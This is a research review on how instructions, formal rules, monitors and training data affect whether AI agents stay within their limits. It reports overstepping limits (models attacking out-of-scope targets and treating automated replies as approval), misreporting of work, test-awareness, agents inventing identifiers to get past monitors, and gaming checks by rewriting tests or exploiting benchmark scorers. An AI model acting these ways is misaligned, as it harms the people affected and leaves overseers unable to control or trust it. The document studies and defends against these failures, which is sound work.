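The direct evidence is weak. In Taghavi and Bhavani's experiment, a model judge rated the finished software 3.46 out of 5 when the agent started coding straight away and 3.51 when it wrote these documents first. Ratings rose for three projects and fell for two. However, the agent worked from the same brief request either way, so the documents added no information about what the user wanted.

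Gloaguen and colleagues provide better evidence that detail helps. They had a model rewrite the issue descriptions in SWE-bench Lite to include steps to reproduce the fault, the expected behaviour and, for new features, a precise specification. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and Qwen3-30B-Coder's from 30.3% to 46.9%. The model that wrote the descriptions had seen the correct fix, although it was told not to reveal it. The gain therefore shows how much detail helps when the writer already knows what a correct result looks like. Users often do know this, for instance when they want to delete particular files.

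Detail doesn't always require more words. For the 138 new tasks, descriptions written by the same procedure averaged 212 words, while the developers' accounts of the changes averaged 415.

A detailed specification may also work better when it is given in stages. Kutomanov cites work by Jiang and colleagues, who merged the requirements for all the steps of each command-line task into a single instruction. The amount of work stayed the same, but agents no longer solved nine of 25 tasks within the original turn limit.

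In regulated work, a specification has readers other than the agent. A bank's auditors may need to know which law required a rule and who approved it. A rule against deleting files on a legal-hold list changes what the agent may do, so it belongs in the instructions however long they get. The approver's name can go in a separate record. The reason for the rule may also belong in the instructions if it helps the agent handle cases the rule doesn't mention, such as backup copies of the held files. This argument is based on how audits work, not on experiments with agents.

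### Rewriting the log-file task

An overlong version of the log-file task might consist of these fourteen sentences:

| Sentence | Keep or cut? |
|---|---|
| You are a world-class system administrator. | Cut. It sets no goal or limit. |
| Our company takes good housekeeping seriously. | Cut. The task is the same without it. |
| This server runs Linux and hosts the web shop, its database and its logs, which are in /var/log/shop. | Keep only the path. The rest doesn't affect which files to delete, and the agent can look it up. |
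| The logs have piled up since we changed servers in the spring. | Cut. The history doesn't change the age limit. |
| Delete the log files in that directory that are older than 30 days. | Keep. This is the goal. |
| Log files are the ones ending in .log. | Keep. Without it, the agent might also delete compressed logs. |
| Age means the time since the last edit. | Keep. Creation dates could select different files. |
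| Anything from the last month should stay. | Cut. It can contradict the 30-day limit. |
| Think carefully and work step by step. | Cut. It adds no information about the task. |
| Run the full set of server health checks before and after. | Cut. The checks take time and might write to the logs, and the user doesn't need their results. |
| Be careful not to break anything. | Cut. "Change nothing else" is clearer and easier to check. |
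| Do not edit the settings file. | Cut. "Change nothing else" covers it. |
| Change nothing else. | Keep. It protects files that the user didn't think to list. |
| When you have finished, report how many files you deleted. | Keep, without the first four words. The user wants the count, and a file listing can confirm it. |

The rewritten version has 30 words instead of 121:

> Delete the files directly inside /var/log/shop whose names end in .log and whose last edit was more than 30 days ago. Change nothing else. Report how many files you deleted.

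The contradiction in the long version is easy to miss. On the morning of 20 August, a file last edited on the afternoon of 20 July is more than 30 days old but less than a month old. An agent that behaved like the models in Laddha and colleagues' experiments would probably follow the 30-day rule, because it comes first, and delete the file without mentioning the conflict.

The instruction "change nothing else" has some experimental support. Kutomanov cites work by Zhu and colleagues on code repair, in which a single instruction to preserve the original code reduced unnecessary editing by about a third.

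The rewrite also adds "directly inside", because the long version didn't specify whether to search subdirectories. To check the cuts, the user could run both versions several times on copies of the directory. If the rewrite fails more often, one of the deleted sentences may have been necessary.

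## Do agents keep to written limits, and can software enforce them?

The rewritten log-file task limits the agent to one directory, but only through a sentence in the model's context, which the model can misread or disobey. In AM-BENCH, agents obeyed nearly every written limit. In other tests in 2026, capable agents had harder goals and more powerful tools, and some went well beyond the scope of their task. Software around the model can also enforce a limit, if the limit can be written as a rule that a program can check.

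### When the limit is only written down

On 28 September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The institute gave the model a security-testing task in a simulated environment and recorded whether it attacked software outside the scope of the test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, an attack on code that other software depends on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. Astra also deceived the simulated developers of the software.

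AISI then explicitly told Astra to confine itself to a list of local parts of the simulation. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target, so vague wording may explain some of the breaches but can't explain all of them.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, while the two older models never asked. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission is a useful safeguard only if the agent can't decide what counts as approval.

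The 29.2% is hard to apply outside this test. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI considers it "possible" that the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. An incident involving another company's model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, gives some reason for concern. During a routine evaluation, AISI found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. On 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident.

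OpenAI's results for Astra look much better. In realistic browsing and office work, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorized transactions or getting around controls. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a simulation in which Astra received 34 serious flags over 54,218 tasks, about one in 1,600, while Sol received 73. The flagged cases included bypassing a safeguard on a production system. However, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did.

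These findings are compatible because a model can improve on average and still get worse in the situations where a breach would do the most damage. Office work seldom gives an agent a reason to attack anyone, while a security test gives it both the tools and a motive.

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on how it described its work to the user. In some tests, it misreported what it had done.

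Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Jain said it was hard to balance staying in scope with pushing through obstacles. Training that rewards an agent for getting past obstacles may well encourage it to treat a limit as another obstacle.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had cut off its most capable systems' internet access and resumed training them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs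 of recognizing when it was being tested, which makes good results on such tests less reassuring.

### Turning a limit into a rule

Cutting off internet access works whether or not the model would follow a written rule against going online. To enforce a more specific limit, such as "list the files before deleting any" or "never delete outside this directory", a program has to detect violations in the agent's sequence of actions.

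*Temporal logic* is a notation for statements about the order of events. To the usual "and", "or" and "not" it adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Both limits fit in one formula:

$$(\neg\,\text{delete} \;\mathbf{W}\; \text{list}) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}\,(\text{delete} \rightarrow \text{inside})$$

The part before ∧ ("and") means that no deletion happens until the agent has listed the files. If it never lists them, it may never delete. $\mathbf{W}$ stands for this kind of "until". $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step", so the rest requires every deletion to be inside the directory. A program can test any run against the formula:

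| Actions in order | Lists before deleting | Deletes only inside the directory |
|---|---|---|
| List, delete an old log, delete another | yes | yes |
| Delete an old log, list | no | yes |
| List, delete a file in another directory | yes | no |
| List, delete the settings file in this directory | yes | yes |
| Do nothing | yes | yes |

The fourth run destroys the settings file without breaking the formula, because neither limit protects that file.

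*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and enforcing limits for agents. Temporal logic was the most common formal method, appearing in 13 of them. The paper defines safety using a version of temporal logic for finite sequences, since a run has an end. This matters for duties such as "report the count", which a program can't declare broken until the run is over, because the agent might still report. But a program can detect a deletion in the wrong directory when the agent proposes it, and stop it.

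### Conditions on tool calls

Many limits don't depend on the order of events, and a developer can attach them to the tool itself. A *precondition* must hold before a call runs, and a *postcondition* must hold afterwards. A tool that deletes one log file might have these:

| When | Condition |
|---|---|
| Before | The file is directly inside /var/log/shop |
| Before | Its name ends in .log and its last edit was more than 30 days ago |
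| Before | The agent has already listed the directory |
| After | The file is gone |
| After | Every other file is unchanged, apart from lines the server added |

If a precondition fails, the harness blocks the call before it changes anything. If a postcondition fails, the damage has already happened, so the tool would need a way to undo it, such as keeping a copy for a week. These conditions protect the settings file from this tool even if the agent ignores its instructions.

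An agent that changes file dates could fool these conditions too, so the harness should record all the dates before the agent starts.

A general command line makes the same conditions much harder to enforce, because the harness would have to work out what any command will do, including commands that run other programs. It is easier to give the agent only two tools, one that lists files and one that deletes a single log. Security engineers call this *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the access its job requires.

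### Before, during and after the run

A program can check the whole plan in advance, each action just before it happens, or the complete record at the end. Dantas and colleagues found 15 studies that check in advance, 8 that check during the run and 6 that check afterwards.

If an agent's possible paths are fixed in advance, software can check all of them before the agent runs. One such system, AgentProof, examined 18 agent workflows and found that 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a rule requiring human approval. Checking a workflow with up to 5,000 nodes took less than a second. But most agents decide what to do as they go, so there is often no complete plan to check.

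Checks during the run can handle an agent that improvises. AgentSpec compares each proposed action with a set of rules, taking milliseconds per rule, and prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents. Such a monitor can check only what has happened and what the agent proposes next, so it can approve an action that is harmless now but commits the agent to a harmful one later. Checking the full record after the run would reveal the whole sequence, but too late to stop it.

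ProbGuard estimates the probability that a run will end in an unsafe situation, based on how often agents in past runs moved from one situation to another. Suppose 5% of agents that list a directory go on to write a command covering every file in it, and 60% of those commands destroy something. After the listing, the risk by this route is 0.05 × 0.6 = 3%. Once the agent writes the command, the risk rises to 60%. A monitor set to intervene at 20% would allow the listing and stop the command.

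In tests with household agents, ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, leaving about a third of it, while the agents completed 80.4% of their tasks. In simulated driving, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance, without false alarms. ProbGuard needs earlier runs from the same kind of work, so it offers little protection in situations that no earlier agent has been in.

### Errors in translating a limit

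Few users can write temporal logic, so developers have language models translate plain instructions into formal rules. The rules are usually well-formed, but they often differ in meaning from the original instructions.

Dantas and colleagues cite results from Planetarium, a benchmark that tests how well models describe tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language, a notation that planning programs can read. GPT-4o wrote valid descriptions 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of them matched the intended task. The best model trained specifically for this work reached 34.2%.

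A model could mistranslate the log-file limits in the same way. It might turn "list the files before deleting any" into "the agent lists the files at some point and deletes files at some point", which is a valid formula but allows deleting first. It might also write "every listing is followed by a deletion", which an agent would break by listing a directory that has nothing to delete. A monitor would enforce either rule as written, without detecting the mistranslation.

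These percentages are only a rough guide to safety rules. GPT-4o is an old model, and the benchmark uses descriptions of whole tasks, which contain much more detail than a rule such as "never delete outside this directory". Short rules may be easier. Dantas and colleagues report that models write well-formed temporal logic more than 90% of the time, but found no study of open-ended tasks in which models got the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time.

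Some systems ask the user about ambiguous wording or break a long requirement into simpler parts. Both methods reduce errors but don't eliminate them. A user who can't read a formula can still judge examples. If the harness shows the five runs in the table above and marks which ones the rule allows, the user will probably notice that it allows deleting before listing. This check works only if the examples include the case that the translation got wrong, and nobody can guarantee that they will.

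### When blocking bad actions leaves the task undone

Even a correct rule can produce a poor result if the agent can't recover after an action is blocked. Dantas and colleagues studied two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the customer-service tasks of τ-Bench. A monitor blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. They call this gap the *verifier tax*.

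The main cause was made-up information. When the monitor blocked an action because the agent hadn't established who the customer was, the agent invented a customer identifier and tried again. The monitor rejected that too, so the agent invented another, and the task made no progress.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an unsafe action gets past the monitor. If each attempt has a 6% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten does is $1 - 0.94^{10} \approx 46\%$. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which similar attempts may not be. But it shows how a monitor can block most unsafe actions and still leave many tasks unsafe.

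Dantas and colleagues hypothesize a deeper reason. Refusals may be rare in the model's training data, so each one puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it makes more mistakes. Those mistakes lead to even less familiar situations. Under the standard theory of imitation learning, total mistakes can then grow with the square of the number of steps. No study in their review tested this hypothesis.

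The evidence for the verifier tax is weak. Dantas and colleagues rated its certainty Very Low, the lowest of four levels on medicine's GRADE scale, meaning that the true figure is likely to be substantially different. The finding comes from a single study of one kind of work, without confidence intervals. Small models may fail many of these tasks even without the monitor, so a low success rate with it on doesn't show how much of the failure it caused. The translation figures and the result for ProbGuard's early warnings also got the lowest rating, as did seven of the nine main claims in the review.

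One person did the review's original screening, and when three of the researchers repeated the search in September, they found ten eligible studies that the first search had missed.

In other experiments, enforcement did not reduce task completion. Agent-C, another system in the review, intervenes while the model is writing a tool call, so that the model produces a permitted call instead of having a forbidden one refused. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and task completion from 66.1% to 70.6%. The agent may have avoided getting stuck because it never had to recover from a refusal, or because GPT-5 is a much stronger model than the two in the τ-Bench study. No experiment has separated these explanations.

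An agent that can't satisfy a rule also needs an acceptable way to stop, just as agents facing impossible tasks needed one. Here, that means refusing account access to customers who can't prove their identity, and telling them so.

### Narrow agents and general ones

Enforcement has worked best for agents with a fixed job. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied *symbolic guardrails*, rules that ordinary code enforces without relying on another model's judgment. They looked at three benchmarks, including τ²-Bench, where customer-service agents must follow a company's policy.

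Agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks when the rules appeared only in the prompt. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of τ²-Bench runs with a violation from 52% to 20%, which is still far too high for a company whose agents issue refunds. In one case, an airline agent could cancel a flight that the customer had already taken, because the rule against it existed only as text.

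Code could enforce 74% of the requirements in the three benchmarks. Simple checks, usually on the values in a tool call, were enough for 95% of these, or about 70% of all the requirements. For example, the cancellation tool can stop the airline agent from cancelling a past flight just by checking the departure date.

The guardrails eliminated a large class of violations, and agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues think a refusal can be useful feedback because the agent learns that its action was wrong and tries a permitted one instead of finishing with the wrong result. The opposite happened in the τ-Bench study. The difference probably depends on whether the agent can tell from the refusal what to do next, which is easier with "Refunds above $50 need approval" than with "action blocked".

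A code check also gives a stronger assurance than a low rate of violations. If the tool blocks cancellations of past flights, neither a customer's wording nor a model's mistake can get around it, provided that the flight records are right and the agent has no other way to cancel. Yet none of the seven enforcement systems that Dantas and colleagues compared fully checked whether the identifiers an agent supplied were genuine, which was the weakness in the τ-Bench study.

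Developers can list the rules for an airline agent because they know its tools and tasks. A general agent, such as a coding assistant with a command line and internet access, might do almost anything. Deleting log files can be the assigned job in one case and sabotage in another, so no permanent rule about log files would suit both. Hong and colleagues found the same divide in how researchers test agents. Of 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety, 61% state no requirements and another 24% state only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining it. The few with checkable rules all concern agents with a specific job.

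General agents can still have a few broad limits, such as no internet access, no changes outside a working directory, and human confirmation before anything irreversible. These limits will sometimes block legitimate work, since a programmer may need the agent to download a library. Developers can reduce this problem by writing narrower rules for each task. The concise log-file instruction already specifies the directory, file type and age limit, so a program could use those details to restrict the deletion tool until the task ends. It couldn't do the same with an instruction to "tidy up the server", which includes none of those details.

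Agents can also cause harm together through actions that are each permitted, for example when one copies customer records into a shared folder and another publishes the folder. Dantas and colleagues list such combinations among the problems that existing methods don't solve.

AISI thinks developers may need both isolation and monitoring for agents that look for ways around a restriction, according to Help Net Security. AISI warns that these measures may become less reliable as models get better at escaping isolation and harder to oversee.

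### Learning rules from warnings

When nobody can list the rules, an agent might discover some of them by trial and error. The simplest feedback for this is a *one-bit danger signal*, which indicates after each action only whether that action was dangerous.

Suppose an agent practises on a copy of the log directory and gets a warning when it deletes the settings file. The file might be protected because of its name, its type, its recent edit or its owner. The agent can test the recent-edit explanation by deleting a recently edited log and checking for another warning. Each trial can at best halve the number of possible rules, so choosing among 1,000 of them takes at least ten trials, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. In practice, the agent would usually need more, especially if some warnings are false alarms.

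If an agent writes down a rule it has inferred, a person can read the rule before anyone relies on it. That is harder when the rule is a habit stored in the model's weights. For example, "Never delete a file edited in the last 30 days" is easy to inspect, and a developer could turn it into a precondition for deleting files.

However, the agent has to do dangerous things to receive warnings, so this kind of learning belongs in a simulation or on a disposable copy. The rule it learns can be no better than the detector. The absence of a warning is only weak evidence of safety, because the agent may not have tried the dangerous action or the detector may have missed it.

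Some systems learn from richer evidence. LogicGuard, which Dantas and colleagues also reviewed, uses a second model to analyze complete runs and propose rules in temporal logic. It did better than two earlier methods at mining diamonds in the game Minecraft. It gives the agent these rules as plain text, so the agent can still break them. Dantas and colleagues say that discovering rules automatically from demonstrations or regulations is still at an early stage, and for now experts write most formal safety rules by hand.

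## How does the quality of training tasks and data affect reliability?

Agents learn how to act from training tasks and examples, many of which contain mistakes. A training task combines an instruction, an environment to work in and a check on the result. A task can be faulty even when each part is sound by itself, because the parts can be inconsistent with each other.

A developer might build a training version of the log-file task by copying a real directory to a test machine, and the copying might set every file's date to today. The instruction is precise and the files are real, but no file is now older than 30 days, and the check still uses a stored list of the twelve old logs that should be deleted. An agent that follows the instruction deletes nothing, reports zero and fails. To pass, it would have to ignore the dates and guess which logs used to be old.

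### Testing a new task

Developers usually test a new task by confirming that the check fails on the starting state and passes on a reference solution, as the Qwen Team do in *The Verification Horizon*. If either result is wrong, the Qwen Team have an agent repair the check and try again.

This construction test catches a check that always passes or looks in the wrong directory, but it would miss the reset dates because neither of its two runs uses the instruction. In the first run, the check fails, as it should, because the twelve logs are still there. It passes in the second run, after a person has deleted the files on the list.

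The construction test can also miss errors in the check itself. Here are three possible checks for the log-file task, each applied to four results:

| Check | Untouched directory | Reference clean-up, reported as "Deleted 12 files." | Whole directory emptied, 12 reported | Correct clean-up, reported as "I removed 12 logs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old logs gone, report contains "12" | fails | passes | passes | passes |
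| Old logs gone, other files unchanged, report reads "Deleted 12 files." | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| Old logs gone, other files unchanged, report contains "12" | fails | passes | fails | passes |

All three checks pass the construction test, but only the one in the last row classifies every result correctly. An agent could leave the directory in $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ different states, counting only which of the eighteen files remain, and the construction test covers two of them. A developer can easily add a few more test cases, such as an emptied directory, a directory with altered dates, and a correct clean-up done in a different way.

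### Filtering out faulty tasks

The Qwen Team found that some instructions in their coding tasks had only a few words and no usable context, or referred to private chat discussions. Some tests checked something unrelated to the task, or expected output that contained a typo from the original code.

The team's AI judge, which filters out such tasks before training, was better at spotting clear instructions than at spotting tests that match them. To assess the tests, it has to work out from the source code which behaviour they cover, and mismatches are often subtle. The next table gives the precision and recall (%) for one judge model, Qwen-Max, with three votes per task. Precision is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that human annotators agreed with, and recall is the share of the annotators' positive verdicts that the judge also gave.

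| What the judge saw | Clarity, precision | Clarity, recall | Match, precision | Match, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 95.5 | 92.2 | 73.5 | 76.6 |
| The task and worked examples | 100.0 | 85.7 | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| The task, examples and the real fix | 100.0 | 83.1 | 75.9 | 87.2 |

If a positive verdict means that the tests match the instruction, as the label's name suggests, about a quarter of the approved tasks in the last row still had mismatched tests. The filter lowers the share of faulty tasks, but passing it doesn't guarantee that a task is correct.

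The judge also found many more faulty tasks among those that an internal Qwen model never solved than among those the model often solved. A developer who collects hard tasks by keeping the ones that agents always fail will therefore get many faulty ones, and their share grows as agents improve. If 10% of tasks are impossible because of a fault, and an agent can't solve 20% of the sound ones, faulty tasks make up 0.10/(0.10 + 0.18) ≈ 36% of the tasks it never solves. For a stronger agent that can't solve 5% of the sound tasks, the share is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.045) ≈ 69%.

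Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro. The gains may come partly from efficiency, since removing impossible tasks leaves more attempts for useful ones.

### Faults in well-known benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified was meant to be a clean version of an older benchmark. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. The audit found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or 16.4% of the full 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems in this round, so 16.4% is a minimum.

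In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the problem description didn't specify. One problem was to make a program show Python's type hints in its diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name crashed. In a further 18.8%, the tests covered functionality that the description didn't mention. For example, one problem's tests came from a change that fixed three bugs, but the description mentioned only one of them.

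Models sometimes passed such tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, GPT-5.2 mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't, and connected it with a particular version of the software. It had probably learned this from release notes during training. A model can therefore pass a faulty problem because it remembers details from its training data.

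OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Investigator agents reviewed them, a researcher made the final decision, and 200 were judged broken, or 27.4% of all the tasks. Human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set posted on the forum LessWrong, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. It is plausible that fewer tasks are unsolvable than broken, since a task with tests that are too lenient is broken but still easy to pass.

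The best models passed 587 of these 731 tasks (80.3%). If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Using the engineers' count of broken tasks, the minimum is 105. The model could have passed them by recalling the original fix, guessing an unstated detail, or writing an incomplete solution that weak tests accepted, all of which would count the same as good work in the score.

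The tests in SWE-bench Verified also accept some wrong solutions. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which an automated attacker, given several attempts, found a known-incorrect change that passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks.

### Full marks for no work

An agent can score well on some benchmarks without submitting any solution, even a wrong one. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that a team at the University of California, Berkeley, built to exploit the scoring software of eight well-known agent benchmarks. Without solving a single task, it scored 100% on five of them, about 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld. The team attributes this to poor isolation, which leaves the scoring software within the agent's reach.

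*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) presents BenchJack, an auditing agent that tries to get the highest possible score without doing the intended work. Developers can run the exploit it produces and see the score, which is easier than judging whether a suspected weakness is real. The results show what a determined attacker could do and don't imply that ordinary leaderboard entries cheated.

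Scoring can also fail without an attacker. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, by ddkang, reports severe problems in eight of ten popular agent benchmarks. One benchmark, WebArena, accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as the duration of a route when the correct answer was 63 minutes.

Faults in evaluation tasks mislead people who compare models or decide whether one is safe to release, but they don't change the model being measured. When a developer trains on a faulty task, the fault can change the model. The same fault may do much more harm in one use than in the other. A task that no agent can pass lowers every evaluation score but provides no learning signal under GRPO. If the tests accept only solutions that use a function name the task doesn't state, training rewards the attempts that happen to guess it.

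### Lenient tests and wrong answers

Leaky tests, which accept some wrong programs, did little damage in one experiment. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes training Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a larger set of about 105 per task. All other settings were the same, and each version was trained five times for 400 steps. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but models trained with the larger set scored only 0.20 points higher on held-out tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75 points.

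The wrong programs were ordinary bugs. The untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs, and their share of the rewards didn't grow during training. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different and none looked like a hack. They did less harm than the "python" checker, which rewarded one habit on every task, probably because a bug that passes the tests for one task usually earns no reward on the next.

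Adding tests did not always make the test set better. A review of all 2,821 rewarded programs that the larger set would have rejected confirmed real bugs in 47.57% of them. Public reports also list wrong tests and wrong reference solutions in the larger set. The result covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short problems, so it is weak evidence about how a capable agent would behave with hours to look for a weakness.

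Wrong reference answers were more harmful. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems, using a model's mistakes as the wrong reference answers. When 10% of the reference answers were wrong, final accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with clean data. When all of them were wrong, it was 9.8 points lower, about the same as when any answer in the right format was rewarded, correct or not.

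A leaky test still rewards correct work, but with a wrong reference answer, correct work fails and work containing the same mistake is rewarded. In the log-file task, someone might produce the reference count with a model that measures age by creation date. An agent that follows the instruction would then fail, and one that makes the same mistake would pass. The model in Zhu and Kang's experiment earned more than twice as much reward for the wrong answers as for the right ones, because it already tended to give the wrong ones. After training on the wrong answers, it beat the untrained model when allowed one attempt per problem, but solved up to 6.1% fewer problems when allowed several, so training had narrowed what it could do.

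Zhu and Kang argue that right answers mislabeled as wrong inflated the results of some earlier studies, which had concluded that wrong answers in training data hardly matter. They checked a dataset that one of these studies had used and found that at least 16.4% of its supposedly wrong answers were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had missed an equivalent form. Once they removed the mislabeled answers, five proposed improvements to the training algorithm did no better than plain GRPO on data with half the answers wrong.

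Human mistakes in the data had similar effects. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. Both sets had 600 examples, so the difference came from their quality.

### Cheating copied from examples

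Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a model to imitate recorded runs, or *traces*, of a stronger model. They usually keep only the traces that passed the check, including any that passed by cheating.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens next. The model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it may edit both. It can find a correct expression, or it can change the target or rewrite the test so that it always passes. A separate program, not used in training, checks the answer against the original problem.

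The experiment had four steps:

1. OpenAI's o4-mini produced about 16,000 traces. It sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution.
2. The researchers kept the 15,599 traces that passed the editable test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, contained cheating.
3. Six models that had not learned to cheat under reinforcement learning alone trained on these traces. They still cheated almost never.
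4. The six models then went through reinforcement learning on 4,000 new problems, with the editable test as the main reward.

Two of the six, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, soon cheated in 80% to 90% of attempts, and their real success collapsed. A developer who tested either model after the third step would have seen nothing wrong. The other four cheated much less or hardly at all, with Llama-3.1-8B staying near zero.

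The share of training traces that cheat seems to matter more than their number. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the number of traces at 2,000 and varied the share that cheated. Llama-3.2-3B cheated in about 80% of attempts after training on a set with 100 bad traces. In the earlier experiment, it cheated in fewer than 20% after training on almost 200 bad traces among 15,599. The smaller set also had fewer honest examples, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that good data can dilute bad data.

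Qwen2.5-7B may also have learned its way of cheating from the traces it had seen. It almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat without any traces, always changed the target to match something it could calculate. The models also differ in size, so the traces may not be the only cause of this difference.

Keeping only the traces that pass a check can increase the proportion that cheat. If 50 of 100 traces solve the task honestly, 48 fail honestly and 2 cheat successfully, the filter raises the share of cheating from 2% to almost 4%. Gupta and Joshi report that filtering on the true result removed the inherited cheating. Checking the true result takes one line of arithmetic for Countdown problems. For the log-file task, it means comparing every file with its original fingerprint, because a trace that emptied the directory would also have passed the check for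 old logs.

### What repairs cost

A developer can often find the worst tasks before training starts. The audit in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* takes 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counts how many pass the original tests but fail a larger, stricter set. Tasks with high counts were largely the ones that later rewarded wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80). Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. Many tasks don't have the second set of tests that the audit needs.

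Models can repair tasks cheaply. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, an automated loop repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for a total of $3.60. But 61.9% of model-written repair tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. The construction test catches this fault, so a developer should run it again after every repair. It won't catch a new test that accepts the reference solution but rejects every other good one.

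Careful human review costs far more. Zhu and Kang had one author correct each database query and another verify the correction, and OpenAI used at least five engineers per problem. Reviewing a million training tasks that way would be too expensive, but checking a sample can at least show how common the errors are. Zhu and Kang looked at only 20 of the supposedly wrong mathematics answers before they realized that many were right.

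### A few good examples or a great many?

*LIMI* (Xiao et al., 2025) argues that a small set of excellent demonstrations may be enough to train an agent. It reports that a model trained on 78 curated demonstrations outperformed one trained on 10,000 examples from another dataset. But the two sets differed in content as well as size, so the result doesn't show that 78 good demonstrations are better than 10,000 equally good ones. The model was also capable before this training, so the demonstrations may only have brought out skills it already had.

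The Qwen Team's experiment with an evaluating agent better separates the effects of quality and quantity. Training on examples the evaluator approved worked better than training on an equal number of random ones, but training on the full set, about twice as large, worked best. The evaluator was not very accurate, and with a better one, the approved examples might have beaten the full set. More data does not help when the reference answers are wrong, because the model learns more mistakes.

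Variety is another reason to collect more examples. *UI-Mate* (2026), a Tencent report on an agent that operates desktop software, points out that automatic data collection favours tasks that are easy to set up. It produces many short tasks in a single program, but few long tasks, transfers between programs or recoveries from errors. The Tencent team sorted its examples into a tree of skills and collected more for the skills that had few. It also broke failed runs into smaller tasks so that the agent practised what it had found difficult. The trained agent completed 41.0% of a set of long office tasks, 17.7 percentage points more than the model it started from. That gain comes from the whole training process, so better coverage may account for only part of it.

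Giving an agent one good demonstration along with the task can help a lot. On 33 of the office tasks, showing *UI-Mate* a successful run of the same task raised its success rate from 17.2% to 35.4%. The demonstration contained details that the instruction left out, such as which tools and formats to use. One example may be enough when the agent only lacks a fact about what the user wants, whereas learning a missing skill takes practice on many tasks.

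None of these comparisons of quality and quantity scored compliance with the task's limits separately from completion. Khalifa and colleagues come closest, because their hidden check distinguishes solving the problem from tampering with it. This is a serious gap because a good demonstration often contains no evidence of the limit the agent followed. A recording of an agent deleting twelve old logs one by one looks the same whether or not the instruction said "change nothing else". To learn the limit, an agent probably needs examples in which the quickest route would break it, such as a directory where one command would delete both the old logs and the settings file. A filter that keeps every completed run would also keep runs that broke the limit by taking that route.
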